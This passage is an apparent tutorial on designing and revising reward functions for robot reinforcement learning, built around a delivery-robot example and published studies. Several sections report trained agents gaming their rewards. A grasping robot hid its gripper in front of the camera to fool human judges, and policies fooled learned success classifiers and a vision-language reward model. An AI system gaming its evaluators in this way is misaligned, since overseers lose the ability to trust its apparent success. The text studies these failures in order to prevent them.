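Calculating returns will not reveal a missing attribute if the designer has not thought of the outcome. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a routine for finding such outcomes. The designer lists every objective of the task, asks why each one matters, and keeps asking until the answers are things people want for their own sake. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". The designer then finds something measurable for each. For the delivery robot,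 "keep to the side" might lead to "don't hold people up", which the simulator can measure as the seconds a person spends standing still or stepping around the robot.

This usually produces too many measurements, so Shi and Knox use a diagram of causes and effects to remove some. They can drop a measurement if the reward function already covers everything that causes it. This saves effort, but it could replace an outcome, such as a contact, with its causes, such as speed and distance. The reward would then specify how to avoid contact, which is the kind of shaping that Knox and colleagues warn against. Shi and Knox describe the method and its mathematics but report no experiments.

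### Scoring agreement over many trajectories

Comparing one pair of trajectories can reveal a fault but does not show how well the reward function agrees with people overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, and the score compares that ranking with the order of their returns, pair by pair:

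σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

- **P** is the number of pairs that the person and the returns put in the same order.
- **Q** is the number they put in opposite orders.
- **X** is the number that tie only in the returns.
- **Y** is the number that tie only in the person's ranking.

A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means that every pair is reversed. Four trips of the delivery robot show how it works:

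| Trip | Person's ranking | Return with c = 5 | Return with c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives without contact | Best | 20 | 20 |
| Waits at the start until the limit | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Touches a person after 5 metres | Joint worst | 0 | −45 |
| Touches a person after 8 metres | Joint worst | 3 | −42 |

The four trips make six pairs. With a penalty of 5, the returns and the person's ranking agree on the three pairs that include the successful trip, so P is 3. The returns put waiting and the contact at 8 metres in the wrong order, so Q is 1. Waiting ties with the contact at 5 metres only in the returns, and the two contacts tie only in the person's ranking, so X and Y are both 1. The score is 2/√(5 × 5), or 0.4. With a penalty of 50, five pairs agree and one ties only in the person's ranking, so the score is 5/√(5 × 6), or about 0.91.

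That high score does not reflect the indifference point of 31%, because all four trips have certain outcomes. The score can also include gambles, ranked by their expected return. For example, the designer could add a gamble in which the robot arrives on 75% of trips and touches somebody halfway on the other 25%. With a penalty of 50, its expected return is 3.75, which ranks it above waiting, with a return of 0. If a person ranks the gamble below waiting but above a trip where contact is certain, the score falls to 0.74.

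The choice of trajectories therefore affects the result, and Muslimani and colleagues advise including very different behaviours. In their test environment, scores based on 12 well-chosen trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200. Another limitation is that the score weights every pair equally. If 99 pairs out of 100 agree, the score is 0.98, even if the one that disagrees compares a crash with a parked car.

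### Experiments with the score

In the 2025 paper's test of the score, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners compared pairs of reward functions for a small version of the food-and-water world that Singh and colleagues used. They chose the function in each pair that trained better policies in 65% of cases without the score and 93% with it. The ranking of trajectories came from the task metric, so it was more reliable than a real expert's might be.

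*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which 11 practitioners had to set the reward weights themselves. They tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. All 11 saw video clips of landings, an expert's preferences between the clips, and the return of each clip under their current weights. Six also saw the score, which updated after every change. The researchers then trained policies on each person's final reward function and measured how often the craft landed on the pad.

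The average success rate was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it (p = 0.042). Practitioners who saw the score also reported a lower mental workload. But the sample is very small, and the standard errors are large (0.18 and 0.20). The group without the score had five people, and its average and standard error could both be 0.20 only if one person's reward function succeeded nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward function had succeeded, the group's average would have doubled.

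Tuning was also slow. The practitioners changed their weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it. Even with the score, most of them had room to improve, since the environment's standard reward function reached a success rate of 1.00.

An algorithm can tune the weights instead. In the same paper, a program chose weights to maximise a smooth version of the score on 148 of the expert's preferences. Policies trained with those weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for practitioners who saw the score.

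The expert was still judging recorded landings, and somebody had to train policies to produce them. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses imagined trajectories instead. Language models first propose a few measurable features and a likely range for each. The method then creates trajectories by drawing a random total for every feature, and collects preferences between pairs that differ in at most two features. For the delivery robot, the question might be whether a 30-second trip that holds people up for 10 seconds is better than a 60-second trip that holds up nobody. The method picks the pairs whose ranking varies most across plausible sets of weights, and fits the weights to the answers.

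Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and highway driving, and measured the results with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The learned reward functions agreed more closely with the intended one than reward functions a language model wrote directly from a description. They also did as well as or better than reward functions learned from real trajectories. The preferences came from a known reward function or a language model, so these results do not show how consistently people would answer questions about trajectories that never happened.

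## Watching the trained robot and finding the fault

Checks before training cover only the trajectories that a person has thought of or a program has generated, and a trained policy produces others. The delivery robot's designer trains a policy on version 2, runs it on 500 simulated trips and saves every trajectory in full, since it may not be obvious which quantities matter until something goes wrong.

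### What to look at after training

The designer should compare the return with the task metric. If both are low, the robot probably hasn't learned much. If the return is high but the task metric is poor, the robot is probably collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, built an automatic warning based on this pattern for small grid puzzles, such as fetching a key to open a door. It appears when the mean reward exceeds 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeed. They describe the warning as a heuristic, not proof of reward hacking. It raised false alarms on simulated running and hopping, where the reward is dense and no single event counts as success.

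Published work often omits the return, which is half of this comparison. Of the eight driving papers with reward shaping that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, only three reported it. Readers of the other five can't tell how much incomplete learning and the reward function each contributed to frequent collisions.

A plot of each reward term shows where the return comes from. For version 1 of the delivery robot's reward, it would have shown the progress term rising while the arrival term stayed at zero, which would have exposed the shuttling at once. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes a series of experiments in which an AI agent revised the training of a four-legged robot. The total reward rose from about 45 to over 100, but the last versions also had stronger rewards for gait, so the total alone doesn't show how much better the robot followed its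 commands.

Nobody can watch every attempt, so a useful selection includes some typical attempts, the worst by the task metric, and any that failed but still earned a high return. Videos should come from more than one angle, because depth is hard to judge from a single camera.

Some faults do not appear on video. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), earlier policies for a four-legged robot drove its joints to their limits for a single time step, which is too short to see. The reward now includes a large penalty for this, and another for force on the feet, to lower the risk of damaging the hardware. In simulated hands, the fingers can sink into the object they are holding. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) found that researchers who measure this at all do so on the human motion the robot is supposed to copy, not on the trained robot's own attempts.

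The designer should also change the surroundings. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm had to put a bright red cube on a block while a similar cube lay nearby. Before fine-tuning, the arm chose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. A designer who always put the red cube in the same place could have wrongly concluded that the arm recognised the colour.

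### Deciding what went wrong

Bad behaviour can come from the simulator, from incomplete learning or from the reward function. Retuning the reward does not correct a physics error, and further training on a faulty reward tends to strengthen the bad behaviour. The designer can narrow down the cause in this order:

1. Replay the bad attempt with one simulator setting changed. If the same actions now succeed, correct the simulator first.
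2. Write down a corrected version of the attempt, changing as little as possible, and compute both returns.
3. If the bad attempt has the higher return, change the reward function.
4. If the returns are about equal, look for an outcome that no term measures.
5. If the corrected attempt has a clearly higher return, look for the fault in the training, such as too little exploration or a robot that cannot sense what it needs to know.

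The replay matters because a simulator can make a good policy look bad. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that places a can in a basket and lets go. The can then flies out, and the benchmark records a failure. The physics engine had detected an overlap between the can and the thin basket wall, although they were not touching. It removed the overlap within one 4-millisecond step, which threw the can out at 22 metres per second. That step falls between two video frames, so a video shows the can flying out but not the cause.

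Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded actions exactly but limited how fast the engine pushes overlapping objects apart, and the attempt passed. On five tasks with containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included an event of this kind. The benchmark's own scripted controller, which has access to the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. Running a scripted controller through a task is therefore an easy way to look for simulator faults before attributing failures to a policy.

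### The loophole test

The comparison in steps 2 and 3 is the test that Knox and colleagues suggest for finding loopholes.

Suppose an arm has 100 steps to put a cup on a shelf. It earns 0.5 points for each step it holds the cup off the table, and 10 points when the cup stands on the shelf, which ends the attempt. After training, the arm lifts the cup at step 20, reaches the shelf at step 50 and hovers there until time runs out. To correct this, the designer keeps the first 50 steps and adds ten in which the arm lowers the cup and lets go.

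The observed attempt earns 80 × 0.5 = 40 points. The corrected one earns 40 × 0.5 + 10 = 30, so the reward function favours hovering. If the arm instead received 5 points once for lifting the cup, the same behaviour would have a different cause:

| Reward for lifting | What the arm does | Observed return | Corrected return | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per step | Hovers at the shelf | 40 | 30 | The reward function favours hovering |
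| 5, once | Hovers at the shelf | 5 | 15 | The arm has not learned to let go |
| 5, once | Slams the cup down | 15 | 15 | No term measures the impact |

The correction has to be something the robot could do. A four-legged robot without a camera can't step around a wet patch, so a trajectory that avoids the patch provides no evidence about the reward function.

The calculation can also go wrong if the learning algorithm discounts rewards internally. Suppose somebody blocks the delivery robot halfway for 30 seconds. Waiting does not reduce the plain return, because the robot still collects the remaining 15 points. With γ = 0.99, those points are worth about 10 if the robot can drive on at once, but only about 0.5 after a delay of 300 steps. Pushing past then has the higher discounted return unless the risk of contact is above about 64%. It is worth computing both returns, because the plain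 returns would correctly show that the reward function is not at fault, and the discounted returns would show that the designer has to change the discount factor.

### Collecting a partial reward

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps. The arm learned nothing when they rewarded only stacking, so they added smaller rewards for reaching the brick (0.125 per step) and lifting it (0.25). Each step on which the bricks were stacked earned a reward of 1.

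While designing these rewards, they found that the arm sometimes held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because stacking meant giving up the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Other versions of the reward led to a grip unsuitable for stacking, because the grasping reward did not depend on how the arm held the brick.

In the version that worked, rewards also rose smoothly, up to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm brought the brick towards its place. Trained policies then stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. Under this reward, an arm that only holds the brick can earn at most 75 points in 150 steps. Popov and colleagues treat a mean return above 100 as a sign of reliable stacking. Calculating the most a robot could earn from part of a task makes the return much easier to interpret.

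Partial rewards can also cause less visible faults. Knox and colleagues cite a team whose simulated racing cars did not take the best line through bends, partly because the reward function favoured the centre of the track. The cars still drove well enough that a viewer could easily miss the fault.

### Satisfying the measurement but not the task

In another failure that Popov and colleagues reported, the arm flipped the brick over. The code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and flipping presumably raised that point without the arm having to lift the brick. Measuring from the right point fixes a fault like this, but changing the weights does not.

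A robot can learn the wrong behaviour because the people judging it misread what they see. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and fitted a reward function to their choices while the robot trained on it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, placed its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour, notes that the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, but did not report how it noticed the problem.

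Software that judges success has the same weakness. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes how a policy can fool a learned success classifier by reaching states unlike any in the classifier's training examples. The paper's remedy is to have a person label a modest number of new states during training.

The drawer experiment in *CriticHack* is a recent example, and its result carried over to a real robot. The robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and its reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. In simulation, training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. The reward and the success rate both improved, so neither revealed the fault. Luo and colleagues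 noticed it because they classified every attempt using the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer does not see.

They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Task completion, from the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |
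| Robometer with the other drawers put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

In simulation, Robometer scored the starting policy's wrong-drawer attempts almost as high as its successes, with averages of 0.61 and 0.64. The average over all attempts was 0.32, because most failures barely moved anything. Luo and colleagues show that, in an idealised form of training, an outcome at first becomes more common at a rate equal to its average score minus the overall average. That difference was 0.32 for the right drawer and 0.29 for the wrong one, so training made both outcomes more common and low-scoring failures rarer. This counts as a near tie in the loophole test, and the missing measurement is which drawer moved.

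The same arithmetic works as a check before training. The designer runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes and sees whether any unwanted outcome scores higher than the attempts it could replace. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run, and it predicted the direction correctly in all nine of their studies. For the repair, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its original place in the simulator, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer.

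### Exploiting the simulator

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed team, reports that simulated hands learning to pick objects up from a table often exploit unrealistic friction. They learn precarious grips, such as a two-finger pinch, that fail on a real hand. The team changed the training task, not the reward. They turned the simulated hand palm up and had it catch falling objects, which encourages it to close all its fingers around them. The resulting policies worked on a real five-fingered hand without further training.

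Dharna and colleagues draw the same distinction between faults in the reward, which usually need a new reward, and faults in the environment, which usually need a change to the environment. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy. In one of their cases, a rule that ended an attempt when a simulated humanoid's torso dropped too low had been preventing behaviour that the reward function allowed. When researchers removed the rule, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground.

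### Avoiding the task

The ByteDance team also trained the hand to turn a cube. They first rewarded the policy for reducing the rotation error and penalized it for letting the cube slip out of position, but the policy just held the cube still. The new reward multiplies two factors, one that grows as the cube approaches the target angle and one that shrinks if the cube drifts out of place. Each quarter turn also adds a large bonus and moves the target another 90 degrees. A hand that holds the cube still therefore stays 90 degrees from its target and receives little reward.

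*Closing the Reality Gap* calls holding still a suboptimal local minimum, meaning that a proper rotation would have earned more even under the old reward. The old reward would therefore have passed the loophole test. The problem was that a clumsy first attempt, in which the cube slips, earned less than doing nothing. When a robot avoids its task, the designer should compute the returns for doing nothing, a clumsy attempt and a success. If the return for doing nothing falls between the other two, the reward function ranks the outcomes correctly but discourages the robot from practising.

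### The delivery robot's contacts

On 470 of the 500 trips with version 2, the delivery robot arrives without contact. It touches somebody on 24 and runs out of time on 6, so the task metric is 94%. The designer watches all 24 contacts. In 21 of them, a group of people is standing across the corridor halfway along, and the robot tries to squeeze through.

The robot tried to squeeze through on 70 trips and succeeded on 49 of them, earning 20 points for each success and 0 when it made contact. Trying to squeeze through therefore earns 14 points on average, while waiting earns 5, so the robot has learned what version 2 rewards. Where chance affects the outcome, the loophole test has to compare averages over many attempts from the same situation, because a single trip that ends in contact scores less than waiting and makes the reward function look sound.

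## Changing the reward and training again

The delivery robot squeezes past groups of people because version 2 rewards it for doing so. The designer could change a weight, add or remove a term, change what ends a trip, or change the simulated corridor. A short calculation shows what each of these would do to the robot's choice, if squeezing through still leads to contact 30% of the time:

| Change to version 2 | Squeezing through, on average | Waiting | Better choice |
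|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 5 | Squeezing |
| Weight: contact costs 50, not 5 | 0.5 | 5 | Waiting |
| New term: −10 for coming within 30 cm of anyone | 4 | 5 | Waiting, barely |
| Removed term: no reward for progress | 5.5 | 0 | Squeezing |
| Ending: contact no longer ends the trip | 18.5 | 5 | Squeezing |
| Surroundings: the group steps aside within the time limit | 14 | 20 | Waiting |

The new term would also subtract 10 points whenever somebody brushed harmlessly past the robot. Changing the surroundings requires no new reward, but it is justified only if real people would step aside.

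### When each change fits

Changing a weight helps when a reward function measures the right outcomes but trades them off badly. Only the proportions between the weights affect the best policy because, as Knox points out, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policies unchanged. Adding the same number to the reward at every step is safe only if all attempts last equally long. A bonus of 0.1 per step would give the delivery robot 10 extra points for a direct trip but 120 for staying out until the limit, so the robot would earn more by stopping just short of the far end than by arriving.

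In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), one set of reward weights worked for every robot in a large simulated collection, but the team changed four of the weights for the humanoids to improve the style of their gait. The team tripled the penalty for straying from a standard pose, from 14.4 to 43.2, and cut the penalty on foot force from 0.008 to 0.006.

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses a language model to revise rewards and instructs it to rescale any term that is much larger than the others. This rule is reasonable for hints about gait but poor for safety penalties, which have to be very large if the designer accepts only rare accidents.

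Adding a new term is appropriate when the reward function does not measure an outcome. In *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025), the two-legged robot Cassie learned in simulation to probe a step with its toe before climbing it. This worked in simulation but caused hardware failures. A penalty for front-foot collisions prevents the behaviour. The team also sets the total reward to zero whenever the penalties exceed the rewards, because large penalties can destabilise training. This floor would cancel nearly all of the delivery robot's contact penalty, since the robot earns at most 0.1 points in the time step when it touches somebody.

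A designer can remove a term that duplicates another or has no visible effect, such as the tiny collision term in the ANYmal reward, and can check the change by training once without it. Removing too much is risky. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward only for forward speed tilted by more than 30 degrees and broke the limits on its posture with an estimated probability of 0.85. That probability was significantly lower with fixed penalties. The paper's method adjusts the weights automatically during training.

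When a rule ends an attempt early, the robot loses all the reward it could still have collected. This discourages early endings if each step earns points, but if each step loses points, the robot may learn to fall over quickly to end the attempt. A large penalty for ending early prevents this. *Fast World Planner* (2026) ends an attempt and subtracts 200 points when a walking robot's body drops below 0.2 metres or any part except a foot hits the ground with more than 10 newtons of force.

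Changing the training environment is appropriate when the simulator has a fault or when a situation comes up too rarely for the robot to learn from it. If only a few trips in a thousand had a blocked corridor, the designer could add more trips with blocked corridors before changing the reward function.

Designers revise a reward function learned from people's judgements by correcting its examples, because it has no hand-written terms to edit. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), early versions of a learned reward gave high scores to unwanted behaviour on real robots. An annotator then sketched the reward that some of those attempts should have received, and the team retrained the reward function and the policy. They typically repeated this two or three times per task.

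Some faults need several changes at once. Mostafa, El-Fakharany and Khaled (2026), in *Predict the Swing, Match the Speed*, trained a policy to fine-tune the movements of a simulated robot that catches a swinging oil-well pipe. With their first reward function, contact was 18% slower, but the policy also learned to close the clamps early, so they landed harder. They then smoothed the policy's corrections, moved the end of the attempt and changed the penalty on force. The final policy's peak force was 22% lower than that of the controller it corrects.

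### Successive rewards on a real robot

After changing the reward function, the designer can train a new policy from random initial parameters or continue training the old one, which is called a warm start. *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (Xie, Clary and colleagues, 2019) shows what can go wrong with a warm start.

Their first reward function paid the simulated robot for copying a recorded motion. The resulting policy could step in place on the real Cassie, but the pelvis shook. The shaking did not affect the task in simulation, but it wears out the hardware. Xie and colleagues replaced the whole reward function with a new one:

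r = 0.5 exp(−ω²) + 0.5 × (reward for keeping the commanded speed)

where ω is how fast the pelvis rotates. They continued training the old policy on this reward with a commanded speed of zero, and the robot learned to stand still. Standing still is a perfect solution, because the pelvis does not rotate and the speed is right. The old reward had taught the robot to step, the new one did not mention stepping, and the policy lost the skill.

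Their solution was to train a new policy from scratch while holding it close to the old one:

1. Run the old policy in simulation with random noise added to its actions.
2. At each state, record the action the policy would have taken without the noise.
3. Train the new policy on the new reward, with a penalty for differing from the recorded actions.

The noise pushes the robot off its usual path, so the recordings show how to recover. To test this, Xie and colleagues trained small networks to copy the old policy from 600 recorded samples. The copy trained on samples recorded with noise scored about 394 points, as many as the original policy, while the copy trained on samples without noise scored 66.

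They repeated the procedure with other rewards and ran the policies on the real robot:

| New reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pelvis and commanded speed | The pelvis shakes | The robot steps in place much more smoothly |
| Low joint acceleration | The movement is noisy | The feet land more softly and quietly |
| Penalty for lifting a foot less than 20 cm | The feet rise up to 10 cm | The robot steps higher, and recovers after treading on boards |

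Each reward function had to describe only the desired change, because the recorded actions preserved the rest. Xie and colleagues contrast this with adding terms to one reward function until it becomes cumbersome. However, no single reward function describes the final behaviour, so a designer who compared trajectories under the foot-lifting reward alone would learn little about how the robot walks. The evidence consists of demonstrations on one robot, without success rates. The real Cassie also took uneven steps that the simulation did not predict.

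### How much of the old policy to keep

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, tested something between a warm start and a fresh one. A language model rewrote the reward function over five rounds. Each new policy began as a blend of the best earlier network and random numbers:

θ = α θ_old + (1 − α) θ_random

Here θ is the set of numbers inside the network, and α is the old policy's share in the blend. The paper argues against simply copying the old policy because the new reward may differ too much from the old one, and because a fully trained network can lose some of its ability to learn. For each new reward function, a search tried 12 blends, trained each for 200 updates and continued with the best.

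The task scores for three simulated robots were:

| Share of the old policy | Four-legged Ant | Humanoid | Shadow Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.3 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| 100% | 11.1 | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| Chosen by the search | 12.1 | 9.1 | 24.3 |

Keeping the whole policy more than doubled the hand's score, but the humanoid scored slightly lower than when it was trained from scratch. The humanoid's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The scores in the top row are identical to those the paper reports for *Eureka*, the earlier method it builds on, so other differences between the two methods may account for some of the gain.

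*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a less favourable result for starting from the best earlier policy. It tested 30 design choices for automated reward revision on nine simulated tasks, and this was not among the four that clearly helped.

Warm starts also make it harder to judge a reward function. If a policy learned a skill in earlier rounds, a good score does not show that training on the current reward alone could have produced that skill. A sensible compromise is to use warm starts while trying out reward functions, then train a policy from scratch on the final one before accepting it.

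### Overfitting a reward function

After many rounds, the designer has a reward function that works with the algorithm, settings and training time used to test it, but it may not work with others. Booth and colleagues call this "reward function overfitting".

Their definition uses the idea of a learning context, which consists of an algorithm, its settings and the environment. Let D₁ be the contexts the designer has tested and D a wider range of contexts. A reward function R₁ is overfitted to D₁ if there is another one, R₂, such that

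M(R₁, D₁) > M(R₂, D₁) but M(R₁, D) < M(R₂, D)

where M is the average task metric of the trained policies. In other words, R₁ wins in the tests and R₂ would have been the better choice overall.

To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues used the food-and-water world of Singh and colleagues, which they call Hungry Thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and the task metric is again the number of steps without hunger. They wrote each reward function as four numbers, [a, b, c, d]:

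- **a** is the reward for a step on which the agent is both hungry and thirsty.
- **b** is the reward when it is only hungry.
- **c** is the reward when it is only thirsty.
- **d** is the reward when it is neither.

Each number could take nine values between −1 and 1. The researchers excluded combinations that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each for 2,000 attempts of 200 steps and added up the task metric over all of training. They ranked the reward functions, changed one setting, and ranked them again.

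Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| What changed | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, six pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

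A reward function's high rank with one setting was therefore almost no help in predicting its rank with another. The reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is an extreme case. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents spent about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger. With 0.99, they spent about 13,000.

Some of this disorder is to be expected, because changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best, so the new ranking is partly for a different problem. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the learner's estimates, does not affect which behaviour is best, yet the rankings were no more consistent when it changed than when the discount factor did.

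Chance also affects the scores, because each one averages only ten agents. One reward function averaged 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated this comparison 30 times, the gap narrowed but remained large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000. They repeated the most extreme discount and learning-rate cases 1,000 times, and those differences also persisted.

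Overfitting a reward function to one algorithm makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable. If a team tunes a reward function with one algorithm, then removes a component and sees the robot do worse, the component may have been useful, or the reward function may have been tuned to it. Knox and colleagues suspect that training time causes a similar problem, because designers probably train the final policy for longer than the policies they used for testing.

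Repeated revision can also improve the policy without bringing the reward function closer to a standard one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between rewards written by language models and the reward supplied with each task. This distance is unaffected by potential-based shaping. It is 0 for rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and manipulation task, and it rose in 10. A smaller distance did not predict a better policy. The supplied rewards also have faults, so moving away from them is not necessarily a mistake.

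### How experts revise rewards

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. All had researched or used reinforcement learning or had passed an in-depth course on it. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The ten best performers would receive a $10 bonus.

The participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions, and all but two tried more than one. Of the 30, 97% used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. They may have done this out of habit from working on harder problems, where a sparse reward often fails.

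To check for overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on each person's reward functions with three standard algorithms. They counted a person's final choice as overfitted if, with at least one algorithm, another of that person's reward functions beat it by more than 20,000 points over 5,000 training attempts. By this measure, 15 of the 22 people they could assess (68%) had overfitted. The threshold is fairly low, since 20,000 points amount to four more steps without hunger in each 200-step attempt, but some differences were much larger. Participant P20 tried a reward function that gave about 28 such steps per attempt with DDQN, then submitted one that gave about 0.2.

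In the other test, which did not depend on learning, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether that policy also did as well as possible on the task metric. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts had submitted a reward function that failed to describe the task in at least one layout. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained an agent, so someone who trained only four agents may never have seen the hardest layout.

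### Scoring states instead of trajectories

The main cause was how participants chose the reward values. Most of them (83%) set each state's reward by how good they thought the state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was the best state and gave it a reward of 1, and that being both was the worst and gave it −1. P25 considered hunger better than thirst, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink for ever, even though the ranking of states looks sensible.

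The returns show why. In the hardest layout of P25's grid, food and water are nine steps apart. Consider a lucky trip, on which the agent does not become thirsty before it reaches the food:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eating until thirst returns, on average | 9 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1) = −9 |
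| Total | 27 | 2.7 |

In the same 27 steps, an agent that stays at the water earns 27 × 0.3 = 8.1. Most trips are worse than this one, because thirst returns on the way to the food 61% of the time.

Knowing about the problem did not always prevent it. Participant P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water. Yet P23 submitted a function that gives a reward of 0.5 for that state, and in the hardest layouts the best policy under it is to stay at the water. Booth and colleagues think such errors support treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as an exact statement of it.

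The study was limited to one small grid world, and 29 of its 30 participants were students, including seven undergraduates. Participants had an hour, while a robotics team may spend months on a reward function. The task also had a known metric, which many real tasks lack. But a robot's reward function has more terms, and the robot has many more possible trajectories, so there is little reason to expect fewer mistakes.

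### Which revisions are legitimate

Knox and colleagues object to trial-and-error design on principle. The reward function states the problem and the learning algorithm is one possible solution, so changing the problem because a particular solution struggles with it is the wrong way round. They consider two kinds of revision appropriate:

- **Correcting the measure of the outcome.** Watching the robot changes the designer's understanding of what counts as a good result, and the designer changes the reward function only to match.
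- **Adjusting separate shaping.** The designer tunes extra rewards that help the robot learn and keeps them apart from the true reward. Shaping is part of the solution, so tuning it does not alter the problem.

The designer can test a change to the reward by asking whether it would still be right with a different learning algorithm. Popov and colleagues' arm flipped a brick because the code measured the brick's height from the wrong point, and correcting that point was right whatever the algorithm. Penalising the shaking of Cassie's pelvis also passes the test, because shaking wears out the robot however it learned to walk. Doubling the delivery robot's arrival bonus to speed up learning fails, unless the extra points count as shaping.

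Whether a new penalty is legitimate depends on why the designer chose it. Raising the contact penalty to 50 is legitimate if the designer would rather have a late parcel than a 30% risk of contact. If 50 is only the largest penalty with which the algorithm still learns, it reflects the algorithm's limits more than the harm of a contact. It then belongs in a temporary training reward, with the true penalty written down separately.

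Booth and colleagues advise designers to define two rewards, one to state the problem and a shaped one to help the algorithm learn. Knox suggests plotting the return under each reward during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls, the policy is exploiting the shaping.

Shaping terms are harder to distinguish from outcome terms on real robots. A penalty on joint torque measures energy use and motor strain, which are outcomes, but designers often tune it until the gait looks right. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that whether a term is shaping can be a matter of judgement.

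### A routine for revisions

The designer of the delivery robot raises only the contact penalty, from 5 to 50, and calls the result version 3. If several terms changed at once, the designer could not tell which had altered the behaviour. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so each version needs several runs, all of the same length.

The new policy makes the same 500 trips as the old one, and the designer records both in a log:

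| Version | Change | Reason | Delivered without contact | Contact | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 per metre away from the goal | Shuttling earned 60 points | 470 | 24 | 6 |
| 3 | Contact costs 50, not 5 | The robot squeezed past groups | 432 | 4 | 64 |

The task metric has fallen from 94% to 86%, although the designer considers version 3 the better robot. The metric counts a contact and a late parcel as equally bad, which the designer now sees is wrong. Changing the metric is legitimate, but replacing it without saying so would make the versions impossible to compare. The designer keeps the old metric, adds the contact rate beside it, and calculates both for every version from the saved trajectories. The designer also decides before the next revision how many late parcels one avoided contact is worth.

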